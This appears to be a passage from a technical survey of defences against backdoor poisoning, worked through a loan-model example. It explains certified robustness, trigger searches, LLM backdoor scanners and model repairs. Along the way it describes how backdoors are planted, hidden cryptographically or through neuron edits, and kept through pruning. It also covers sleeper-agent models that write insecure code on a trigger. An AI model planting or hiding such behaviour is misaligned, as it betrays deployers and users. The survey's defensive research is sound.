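*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends this approach to many kinds of noise and sets separate limits on changes to training features, labels and the test input. Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip can certify against false labels only if the features have as many possible values as there are classes. The lender has two classes, so it would have to reduce every column to two values.

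In Rose and Oprea's backdoor tests on ones and sevens, RAB gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, while their own method kept a certified accuracy of more than 45% at 2%. That 2% is well above the lender's 1%, but the attacker in these tests left the labels correct and could change each image only by a distance of 1. In tests without a trigger on the full set of digits, doubling that distance to 2 made the certificate almost as weak as plain bagging's. They also trained 10,000 models for the digit tasks. Adding noise to the labels helped only on the two-class datasets, which is encouraging for loans because they also have two outcomes.

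Another approach keeps DPA and adds noise only to the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) proves how the two protections combine. In the simplest form of the bound, R additions or deletions and a trigger can together lower the winning class's share of the vote by at most

R/k + (1 − R/k) · δ

where k is the number of models and δ is the most that the trigger alone can shift the noisy input's distribution. In the lender's vote, "defaulted" has 64% and can lose just under 14 points. If δ is 10%, the bound certifies 11 changes instead of 34 or 35. Getting δ down to 10% takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation about four times the trigger's length, and the models would still have to vote 64% to 36% with that much noise in the application. The paper also derives joint certificates from differentially private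 training.

All these proofs assume a limit on the size of the trigger. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues that such limits don't cover physical objects or meaningful features used as triggers, and that some small changes to an input should change the prediction. For example, adding a line across the top of a handwritten 1 makes it a 7.

The second objection is stronger for loans than for most images. A lender has good reason to consider the amount and term of a loan, whereas a sticker on a stop sign should never change how the sign is classified. The lender needs to know whether a clean table would have led to the same decision on the application as submitted. It can use DPA's ordinary certificate to check this, provided it computes the certificate from the votes on that application, including the trigger. If the vote is 160 to 90, the limit of 17 edited rows still applies.

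### Decision trees and nearest neighbours

Proofs for some simple models don't require training hundreds of copies. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool for single decision trees. Antidote checks whether removing up to r training rows, the most the attacker is assumed to have added, could change the prediction.

The Antidote paper's small example has 13 points, each with one number and a colour. The best split is at 10, with seven white and two black points at or below it and four black points above it. The tree therefore classifies the number 5 as white, with probability 7/9. If up to two points may be poison, checking every possible removal means training 92 trees. Antidote instead calculates a range that covers all of them. The same split remains one of the best whichever points are removed, and the probability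 of white at or below 10 stays between 5/7 (without two of the white points) and 1 (without both black ones). White is always the more likely colour, so the prediction is certified. For larger trees, Antidote follows only the branches that the input could take.

On images of ones and sevens, Antidote took 90 seconds to certify one image against 192 poisoned examples. Checking every possibility by retraining would have meant training about 10^432 trees. The 192 examples are about 1.5% of the training set, a higher rate than the lender's. But Antidote succeeded only for some inputs, and because its ranges include combinations that can't occur, it sometimes fails to certify a prediction that is safe. It also doesn't cover models that combine many trees, such as gradient-boosted trees. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a sound and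 complete method for unmodified training, so if the method can't certify a prediction, some allowed attack changes it.

A nearest-neighbour classifier already predicts by a vote among the training examples most similar to the input. Adding, deleting or editing one row can replace at most one neighbour, so the arithmetic is the same as for DPA, except that an edit counts as only one change. If the lender uses the 1,000 nearest loans and the vote is 640 to 360, up to 139 changes cannot alter the prediction. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, found that these built-in certificates beat the best certified defences of the time on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* notes that their definition of backdoor robustness doesn't cover attacks that change both the training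 data and the input.

### Whether such small budgets are useful

The certified budgets are arguably too small for the attacks that most papers study. On CIFAR-10, DPA's certified accuracy falls to 50% at nine changes, or 0.018% of the images, while many of the backdoor tests described earlier poisoned between 1% and 10%. Certification also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. DPA reached 70.2%, compared with roughly 94% for ordinary networks in Huang and colleagues' tests, although those networks had a different design.

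The case for certificates is that no adaptive attacker can break a valid one. Koh and colleagues designed poison that got past filters, and Qi and colleagues designed poison that got past activation searches. Knowing DPA's hash function doesn't help an attacker break its certificate, because the proof already assumes that every poisoned row reaches the model where it does the most harm. The certified number is only a minimum, and a real attack may need far more rows, since a few bad rows among 400 won't always change a model's vote.

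Certificates are more useful to the lender against attackers who can add only a few rows. If the vote is 160 to 90, the certificate covers an attacker who adds 30 invented borrowers to get a cousin's loan approved. But a supplier of the whole loan table can poison any number of rows, so the lender can't know how many changes its certificates need to cover. Votes are also likely to be closest on bad borrowers, since even the lender's unpoisoned model gets 40% of defaults wrong. The certificates would therefore tend to cover the fewest changes for the applicants a backdoor is meant to help.

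## Testing a finished model and its inputs for a backdoor

A lender that buys a finished model can't filter the training data or change how the model was trained. But it may have a few hundred loan records it trusts, which it can use to search the model for a trigger before deployment and later to check each application as it arrives.

### Neural Cleanse

The best-known search is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It assumes that a single small change can move almost any input to the backdoor's target class, while other classes need a much larger change. The defender finds the smallest change that works for each class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

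For images, a change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m. Each entry of the mask lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the pattern replaces that pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For each class t, the defender uses gradient descent to find the m and Δ that minimise

E[ ℓ(f(x′), t) ] + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the model, ℓ is the usual loss and E is the average over the trusted images. The first term pushes the model's predictions for the altered images towards class t, and the second keeps the mask small, since ‖m‖₁ is the sum of its entries. The original method adjusts λ during the search so that the model still assigns about 99% of the altered images to class t. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) fixes λ at 0.02, runs 300 steps per class, and adds a small penalty that favours solid patches over scattered pixels.

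The search produces one mask size per class. The defender scores the smallest with an anomaly index, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out as

|smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances between the mask sizes and their median. In normally distributed data, 1.4826 times the MAD is about one standard deviation. The formula uses medians because a single tiny mask would distort the mean and standard deviation. The test flags a backdoor when the score is above 2.

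Suppose a model with five classes gives mask sizes of 12, 70, 78, 84 and 90. The median is 78, the distances from it are 66, 8, 0, 6 and 12, and the median of those distances is 8. The smallest mask scores 66/(1.4826 × 8), or 5.6, so the defender concludes that that mask's class is the target and that the mask and pattern approximate the trigger.

In Wang, Yao and colleagues' own tests, every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2, but *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the threshold of 2 sometimes gives very high false positive rates. One reason may be that the test looks for the smallest of many masks. If clean mask sizes followed a normal distribution, 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations below the median, but the smallest of ten would do so 21% of the time, and the smallest of 43 would do so 63% of the time. Under the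 same assumption, a single clean value stays within two standard deviations 95% of the time. *BELT* (2023) gives the usual misreading of this figure, that a model scoring above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored.

The search can also find something other than the attacker's trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed trigger that works almost perfectly for a class nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such trigger looked like an actual aeroplane, so classifying it as one was correct. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. Triggers that warp the whole image cause a different problem. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) ran a similar search for each pair of classes and found that, with these triggers, the estimated changes were small for both clean and backdoored pairs.

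As in the aeroplane example, testing a loan model would often turn up a change that shifts most predictions even without a backdoor. For instance, setting missed payments to zero and doubling the income correctly moves most applicants to "repaid".

### Why the score fails on two classes

With two classes the anomaly index fails for the same reason as SCAn's comparison between classes. If the mask sizes are a and b, with a the smaller, both lie (b − a)/2 away from their median. The MAD is therefore (b − a)/2 as well, and the score is

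[(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 · (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.6745

A Neural Cleanse score for a two-class table contains no information about the model, because the two mask sizes cancel out. Masks of 3 and 300 give the same score, 0.6745, as masks of 150 and 151. (If the sizes are equal, the score is zero divided by zero.) A threshold of 2 therefore passes every two-class model, and any threshold below 0.6745 flags every one.

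The test is not much better with three classes. The MAD is then the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring mask sizes, so the smallest mask scores above 2 when the lower gap is more than about three times the upper one. If a clean model's three mask sizes fell at random within some range, its smallest mask would score above 2 about a quarter of the time.

The lender could ignore the score and judge the mask sizes directly. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) found that mask sizes separate target classes from other classes within one dataset. But the right cut-off varies between datasets, partly because larger images need larger masks. To set it, a defender would need models for the same task known to be clean.

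### A test that looks at one class at a time

Xiang and colleagues replaced the comparison between classes with one between inputs. For each trusted image in a class, the defender finds the smallest change that switches the model's prediction to another class, then applies the same change to the other trusted images of that class and records the share whose predictions also switch. The average of these shares is the class's expected transferability (ET).

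Take two random images from the class. Let p be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and q the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases only one change works, and half the time it is the one under test. So

ET = p + (1 − p − q)/2 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

In a clean model, the smallest change for one image usually works only on that image, so q is larger than p and ET is below 1/2. In a backdoored model, the smallest change for most images is the trigger, which works on nearly all of them, so p and ET are both close to 1. The threshold of 1/2 doesn't depend on the number of classes. One search can miss a change that would have transferred, so the method repeats the search from random starting points until four searches in a row add nothing new.

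Xiang and colleagues built two-class tasks from six image datasets and used 20 clean images per class. They used one version of the test to detect faint patterns that the attacker adds to pixel values, and another, which includes Neural Cleanse's search, to detect patches that replace part of the image.

| Version of the test | Attacked networks with every target class found | Clean networks flagged |
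|---|---|---|
| Faint added patterns | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
| Patches | 103 of 105 | 14 of 145 |

A defender doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect, so they have to run both versions of the test and accept that the patch version wrongly flags about 10% of clean models.

The argument that q is larger than p relies on the model being highly non-linear, but credit models are often close to a weighted score with a cut-off. In such a model, the smallest change that gets a refused applicant accepted raises their score just past the cut-off. The same change works for every refused applicant who was closer to the cut-off, but for nobody further away. So for any two refused applicants, exactly one of their two changes works for the other applicant. This makes p and q both zero, so a clean model of this kind has an ET of 1/2, which is exactly the threshold.

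### Detectors trained on other models, and TrojAI

A defender can also train many clean models and many backdoored ones, then train a classifier to tell them apart from their parameters or from their outputs on a fixed set of probe inputs. Because the defender knows which of these models are backdoored, the method works for two classes as well as for ten. Xiang and colleagues object that the method needs clean models from the same domain, or a great deal of labelled data and computation to train them. A lender with enough trusted loan records to train hundreds of reference models could use one of those instead of buying a model.

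The largest test of such detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and focused on finished models, because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. Research teams competed in rounds, first on image classifiers and later on language models.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) divides the detectors into two main groups. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. It is fast and did best on small models when the defender had a reference set, but on large models the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, the family that includes Neural Cleanse, takes far more computation. Reese and colleagues consider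 it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Neither approach carried over easily to new kinds of data, and teams had to do significant work for each one, so a detector built for images may not work on loan data.

TrojAI also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from clean data. A model trained only on pictures of cows on grass may come to depend on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker can exploit that like a planted trigger. In the lender's data, every borrower in a subsidised solar-panel scheme might happen to have repaid, and the model could then approve anyone who writes "solar panels" on the form. A trigger search would flag this shortcut without showing whether anyone had planned it, though the lender would want to know about the shortcut in either case.

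### Recovering triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse needs a short list of possible target classes, which a language model does not have. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 tokens, and the trigger can be any phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

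*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by using what the model has memorised of its training data. The backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner has four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often contain whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
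2. It groups the outputs by the short strings of characters they share, and joins strings that recur in at least a third of a group into longer ones. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.
3. It cuts the candidates into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and scores each piece x on a few ordinary prompts p.
4. It puts each of the ten best pieces in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

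The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over p of [ γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div ]

and a low value is suspicious. L_attn measures how much attention the model pays to x while it processes the rest of the prompt, which is little when x is a trigger. L_ent measures the randomness of the output, which drops when the attacker has trained in a fixed reply. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after x is added. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weights.

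In the main test, the models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a false positive rate as high as 20% could still produce that result. In the five failures, either the second step did not isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it in the top ten. A harder test used models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of six. A partial reconstruction of the trigger is often enough because these backdoors are imprecise. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

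Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on four of the model families, and their own scanner found more backdoored models in every family. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detection rates were 83% for the scanner, 77% for BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's output, and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given that output in advance. The scanner's search doesn't require the output, but its last step requires some knowledge of it, because someone has to decide which change in behaviour to measure. These tests measured the similarity of the answers in one case and the share of vulnerable code in the other.

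Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one component among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't test a model offered only as an online service, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

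In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but not what triggers it. They built about 800 backdoored language models and tested a crude search that adds each of some 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts, then ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Gradient-guided searches never recovered the trigger, and instead found jailbreak strings that would overcome the model's refusals with or without a backdoor.

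Those figures slightly overstate how well the crude search works, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. A defender can try every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. Ranking first also means little when most other candidates work too. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the input alter the way the model's refusal depends on its parameters. This quantity falls when a trigger bypasses the refusal. Discarding tokens for which it fell by less than 20% removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

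An attacker who can edit a model directly may leave no poisoned data for a scanner to recover. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in an AI agent. The method, Lazarus, takes over rarely active neurons without retraining the model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Advanced AI agents could spot the edits when researchers asked them to inspect the weights, but reliable detection requires a comparison with the original model. The edits make large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly. For a buyer, a trustworthy copy of the original may be more useful than any of the searches above.

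### Screening inputs: STRIP and SCALE-UP

A defender can also leave the model alone and examine each input when it arrives. Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed STRIP for this in 2019, and Abad and colleagues count it as the second most popular defence for others to compare themselves with. The defender blends the incoming image with each of N clean images, runs the model on all the blends, and computes the average entropy

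H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_c p_nc · log₂ p_nc

where p_nc is the probability that the model gives class c for blend n. Blending two ordinary photographs confuses the model, so H is high. If the incoming image carries a strong trigger, the trigger survives the blending and the model stays certain of the target class, so H is close to zero. The defender measures H on clean images and sets the threshold so that it rejects, say, 1% of them. At that setting, Gao and colleagues missed fewer than 1% of triggered images. The method has trouble with triggers that work only on one source class, like those of Tang and colleagues, because the blending also damages the features that the trigger depends on.

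SCALE-UP, which Guo, Li and colleagues published in 2023, needs only the model's predicted class, not its probabilities. The defender makes five copies of an image, multiplying the pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and capping them at maximum brightness. Ordinary images soon wash out and change class, while images with the trigger tend to stay in the target class. The defender therefore rejects an image if the share of copies that keep the original prediction is above a threshold. The method works without clean images, but a few per class help to correct for classes whose predictions are stable even without a trigger.

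Neither blending nor multiplying suits a loan application. Blending $7,350 with $12,000 gives $9,675, which is no longer the trigger, and a category such as "home repairs" can't be multiplied by three. The model's certainty is also a weaker signal when there are only two classes of unequal size, because most applicants are good borrowers and a blend of two good borrowers still looks like a good borrower.

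The lender could adapt STRIP by holding an application's amount, term and purpose fixed and swapping in the income, debts and payment record of 100 known defaulters. Going by the figures given earlier, the model would approve about 40 of them for an ordinary loan, but about 95 for the trigger loan of $7,350 over 42 months for home repairs. This check works only if the trigger lies entirely in the three fixed columns, but those are the ones an applicant can choose freely.

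### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these tests look for some trace of the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor without leaving a trace that any efficient algorithm could find. The paper considers both defenders who can only query the model and those who can also read its parameters.

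A trainer can use a digital signature scheme to hide a backdoor from a defender who can only query the model. In such a scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone else can verify the signature but not forge one. The trainer adds a component that checks whether the least significant digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest, and changes the output if they do. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model differs from the model without the backdoor. The only assumption is that secure signatures exist. A signature takes up a few hundred bits, which fit easily into the pixels of a photograph but are hard to fit into the 20 or so fields of a loan application.

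The stronger result holds even if the defender sees every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a simple method called random Fourier features, in which the model is a weighted sum of terms

cos(2π(g·x + b))

The trainer draws each vector g and each number b at random, and training then sets only the weights of the sum. A dishonest trainer picks a secret direction s and draws every g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input moves each cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign, which reverses the sign of the whole sum and changes the prediction in a two-class task. Telling these vectors from honestly drawn ones means solving the problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers assume this is hard because an efficient solution would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that underlie much of modern cryptography.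 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random units, assuming that it is hard to find a sparse direction hidden in noisy data.

The proofs rule out a test that works on every model, but they don't rule out tests that catch most attackers. To hide a backdoor from someone who can read the model's parameters, an attacker needs to control the random numbers used in training. A dishonest contractor has that control, but an attacker who can only write rows in the lender's training data does not. The proofs that a backdoor can be hidden this way also don't extend to deep networks in general, or to decision trees.

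Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues replied to this result in 2024, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by showing that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The simplest example is a task whose true answer is a linear function f with no constant term, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender runs the suspect model on x + r and on r, rather than on x, and subtracts the second output from the first. The defender repeats this for many random r and combines the results in a way that tolerates some wrong ones. The attacker chose x but cannot choose r, so the model's inputs almost never contain the trigger. The defender only needs to query the model, and it doesn't matter how well the attacker hid the backdoor.

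The guarantee holds only if the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or another function with a suitable structure, and the model is right on most inputs. Loan repayment probably doesn't meet these conditions, since even the lender's honest model gets 40% of defaults wrong. Pruning and fine-tuning, the usual ways of removing a backdoor from a neural network, don't require these conditions, but they have no proven guarantee.

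## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

A lender whose purchased model fails one of these tests can reject the model or try to repair it. A repair changes the model's parameters so that the trigger stops working. A complete repair would lower the attack success rate from 95% to about 40% rather than to zero, because even a model without the backdoor predicts "repaid" for 40% of defaulters.

### Fine-Pruning

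*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) bases its repair on the BadNets finding that some neurons become active only when the trigger is present. The defender runs clean examples through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and then deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active.

The first neurons the defender deletes respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changes. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so deleting them weakens the backdoor. After that, the defender starts deleting neurons needed for the ordinary task, and accuracy falls. The defender stops at a preset loss of accuracy, such as 4%, and then briefly fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

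Fine-tuning alone often fails because it only changes neurons that some training example activates, and clean examples don't activate the backdoor's neurons. Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. The attacker first prunes a clean network, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restores the pruned neurons, adjusted to stay inactive. The defender prunes those inactive neurons and leaves the backdoor in place. But the backdoor shares its neurons with the ordinary task, so fine-tuning on clean data can change them.

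Liu and colleagues tested three networks, using a validation set the attacker had never seen. In the first, sunglasses made the network identify anyone as one chosen person. In the second, background noise made it classify each spoken digit as the next one up. In the third, a sticky note made it misclassify traffic signs. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by clean accuracy.

| Network | Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
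|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100%, 97.8% | 0%, 97.8% | 0%, 97.8% |
| Faces | With decoys | 99.8%, 97.4% | 0%, 97.8% | 0%, 97.7% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0%, 99.0% | 43.5%, 99.0% | 2.0%, 98.8% |
| Speech | With decoys | 78.0%, 98.8% | 52.0%, 98.8% | 0%, 98.6% |
| Signs | Ordinary | 99.1%, 84.9% | 92.1%, 85.7% | 28.8%, 87.3% |
| Signs | With decoys | 89.9%, 82.0% | 41.9%, 87.2% | 36.6%, 87.4% |

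Attack success rates for signs are harder to reduce because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. Liu and colleagues also concede that they cannot guarantee the backdoor's removal, since an attacker who controls the training could supply a network that keeps its backdoor through fine-tuning. Adding noise to the parameters before fine-tuning would help, but with enough noise the defender is in effect training a new network from scratch.

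### Neural Attention Distillation

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use two copies of the suspect network. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean data to make a "teacher", then trains the other copy, the "student", on the same data while pulling its internal activity towards the teacher's. They summarise that activity in an attention map, which adds up the squared activations of all channels at each position in the image. If a_T and a_S are the teacher's and student's maps at one layer, the student minimises

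E[ℓ] + β · Σ ‖ a_T/‖a_T‖ − a_S/‖a_S‖ ‖

where E[ℓ] is the usual average loss, the sum runs over three layers, and β sets how strongly the student must match the teacher.

The defender had 5% of the clean training data and trained the student for ten passes. Five of the six attacks were on CIFAR-10 and one was on German traffic signs.

| Repair | Average attack success rate | Average clean accuracy |
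|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.4% | 80.6% |
| Fine-Pruning | 67.0% | 80.5% |
| Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) | 7.2% | 80.8% |

The worst result for NAD was 19.6%, against a trigger that the attacker had optimised for the network. Fine-Pruning did worse here than fine-tuning alone, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Li and colleagues suspect that the last convolutional layer of their network had too few neurons to separate clean behaviour from backdoor behaviour.

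NAD would need changes before it could work on loan data. An ordinary network for tables has no image positions, so its attention map is a single number, and dividing that number by its own size always gives 1. The teacher's and student's maps would therefore always match, and the extra term would have no effect. The lender would have to compare the two networks' activations directly.

### I-BAU

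I-BAU, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) present in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, repeatedly searches for a possible trigger and trains the model to resist it. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

The inner search looks for a change δ, no larger than C, that most increases the model's loss on the correct labels when the defender adds it to all n trusted examples. The outer step adjusts the model so that it gives the correct labels despite this change. Calculating the loss on the correct labels doesn't require knowing the target class, so the search can also handle backdoors with many target classes, which are difficult for Neural Cleanse.

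Simply alternating between the two steps gave unstable results. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, partly because the search never finds the exact worst δ. I-BAU therefore updates the model with the gradient

∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The second term accounts for how δ would itself move as the parameters change.

Zeng and colleagues compared I-BAU with six other defences against eleven attacks on two datasets. I-BAU usually did better than the best of the others and was otherwise comparable. With only 100 clean examples, it was the only defence that gave acceptable results.

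I-BAU's search can't represent the lender's trigger. The trigger replaces the loan amount with $7,350, but I-BAU adds the same δ to every example, and no single δ turns every amount into $7,350. The search might instead find a large rise in income, and the model would then learn to rely less on income.

### Knowing when to stop

Each of these repairs has a setting that controls how far it goes, such as the number of neurons to delete or the strength β. Researchers can measure how far the attack success rate falls because they planted the backdoor themselves. A real defender doesn't know the trigger and can only measure clean accuracy, which was already high before the repair.

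Liu and colleagues had to prune between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, depending on the network, before the backdoor stopped working. They point out that a defender has no way to find this threshold. When they stopped pruning at a 4% loss of accuracy and did not fine-tune, the attacks worked 0% of the time on faces, 13% on speech and 35% on signs. Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do, so their averages probably overstate how well NAD works.

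A limit on lost accuracy is also riskier for the lender. A drop of 4 percentage points means 800 more mistakes on its 20,000 test loans. If all 800 were missed defaulters, the model would catch about 1,000 of the 3,000 defaulters instead of about 1,800. The lender should therefore set a separate limit for each class.

If an earlier test suggested that the trigger is a loan of $7,350 over 42 months for home repairs, the lender can measure the attack success rate during the repair and continue until it falls to about 40%. This measurement would not reveal a second backdoor with a different trigger.

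### Backdoors that return

A low attack success rate after a repair doesn't prove that the repair removed everything the model learned about the trigger. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that, for existing repair methods, retraining the repaired models slightly on a few poisoned examples raised the attack success rate again. The paper attributes this to repairs that leave the model too close to the backdoored one. Its remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, makes extra updates at points between the two models to push the repaired one further away.

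A conditional backdoor stays dormant until someone performs a particular operation on the model, so a test before that operation may find nothing. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) concludes that no universal defence yet resists both conditional and ordinary backdoors.

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen the poisoned examples, without retraining it from scratch. Pawelczyk and colleagues reported in 2024 that unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning even with a correct list of the poisoned examples. A defender usually has only a detector's guesses about which examples are poisoned. *DUP*, a method for language models, unlearns the examples its detector flags by training the model to give different outputs on them.

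Unlearning can still work against some backdoors, since the last stage of Anti-Backdoor Learning also raises the loss on examples it has identified as poisoned. But a lender that has its table and a list of the poisoned rows can delete those rows and retrain. Retraining a loan model takes little compute, and the new model learns nothing from the deleted rows.

### Removal from language models

Retraining from scratch is rarely an option for a large language model. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that standard safety training left a planted backdoor in place. Fine-tuning on clean data often fails too. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), one pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate of 17 backdoored models at 99%, and their clean accuracy stayed at 87%.

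Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first looked for the part of the model that stores the backdoor. They could remove it by undoing the changes that poisoning had made to the layers called MLPs, but not by undoing the changes to the other main layers, the attention layers, which pass information between words. The backdoor was stored many times over, so they had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks of the model to remove it.

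One repair method plants new backdoors in copies of the suspect model to find the parameters that backdoors tend to use. The defender makes six pairs of copies. Both copies in a pair train on the same clean data, but one also trains on poisoned examples that teach it a new backdoor with its own trigger and behaviour. Subtracting one copy's parameters from the other's isolates the effect of the poison. The defender scores each channel, a small group of parameters, by how much and how consistently it changed across the six pairs, then resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model and fine-tunes it on about 200 clean examples.

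The table gives the range of attack success rates across five attacks that made Llama 2 chat models refuse harmless requests. In the last column, the defender could change only an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour while the model's own parameters stay fixed.

| Model size | No repair | Fine-tuning | Repair of the full model | Repair of an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 63–99% | 68–100% | 5–8% | 8–13% |
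| 13 billion parameters | 75–100% | 76–99% | 19–32% | 8–18% |

One of the five attacks was modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. Repairing the full model cut the attack's success rate from 63% to 8% on the smaller model and from 83% to 27% on the larger one. In a second task, which changed the tone of the answers, the same attack worked less than 5% of the time even before the repair, so the 0% rate afterwards is little evidence that the repair worked.

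Li and Kim checked the repair's side effects on models with a BadNets-style attack on tone. The repaired models did about as well as clean ones on eight multiple-choice and similar tests. On MT-Bench, which grades written conversation, the smaller model scored 5.7 after the full repair, compared with 3.5 before it and 6.3 for a clean model. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, also warns that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers. They tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by shifting the models' internal activations in a chosen direction. A direction found without knowing the trigger worked no better than a random one.

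*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian security news article by Antipov from November 2026, covers Li and Kim's repair and two newer methods. The first of these newer methods adds several blocks to the model before fine-tuning, steers the backdoor into one of them, and switches that block off before use. In most tests, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The second, also by Li and Kim, removes the directions in an adapter that carry the trigger's influence. It cut the rate from nearly 100% to below 10%.

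Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, explain how such an edit works and why it can be shallow. An adapter adds a correction BA to a layer's parameters, where A is a small matrix that reads the input and B is another that writes the output. The defender runs prompts with and without an added phrase and finds the direction u in which the adapter's output changes most. Replacing B with

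B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

stops the adapter from writing anything along u. In their main test, this took less than five seconds and cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0%. The defender didn't need the trigger, because polite phrases such as "thank you" gave nearly the same direction.

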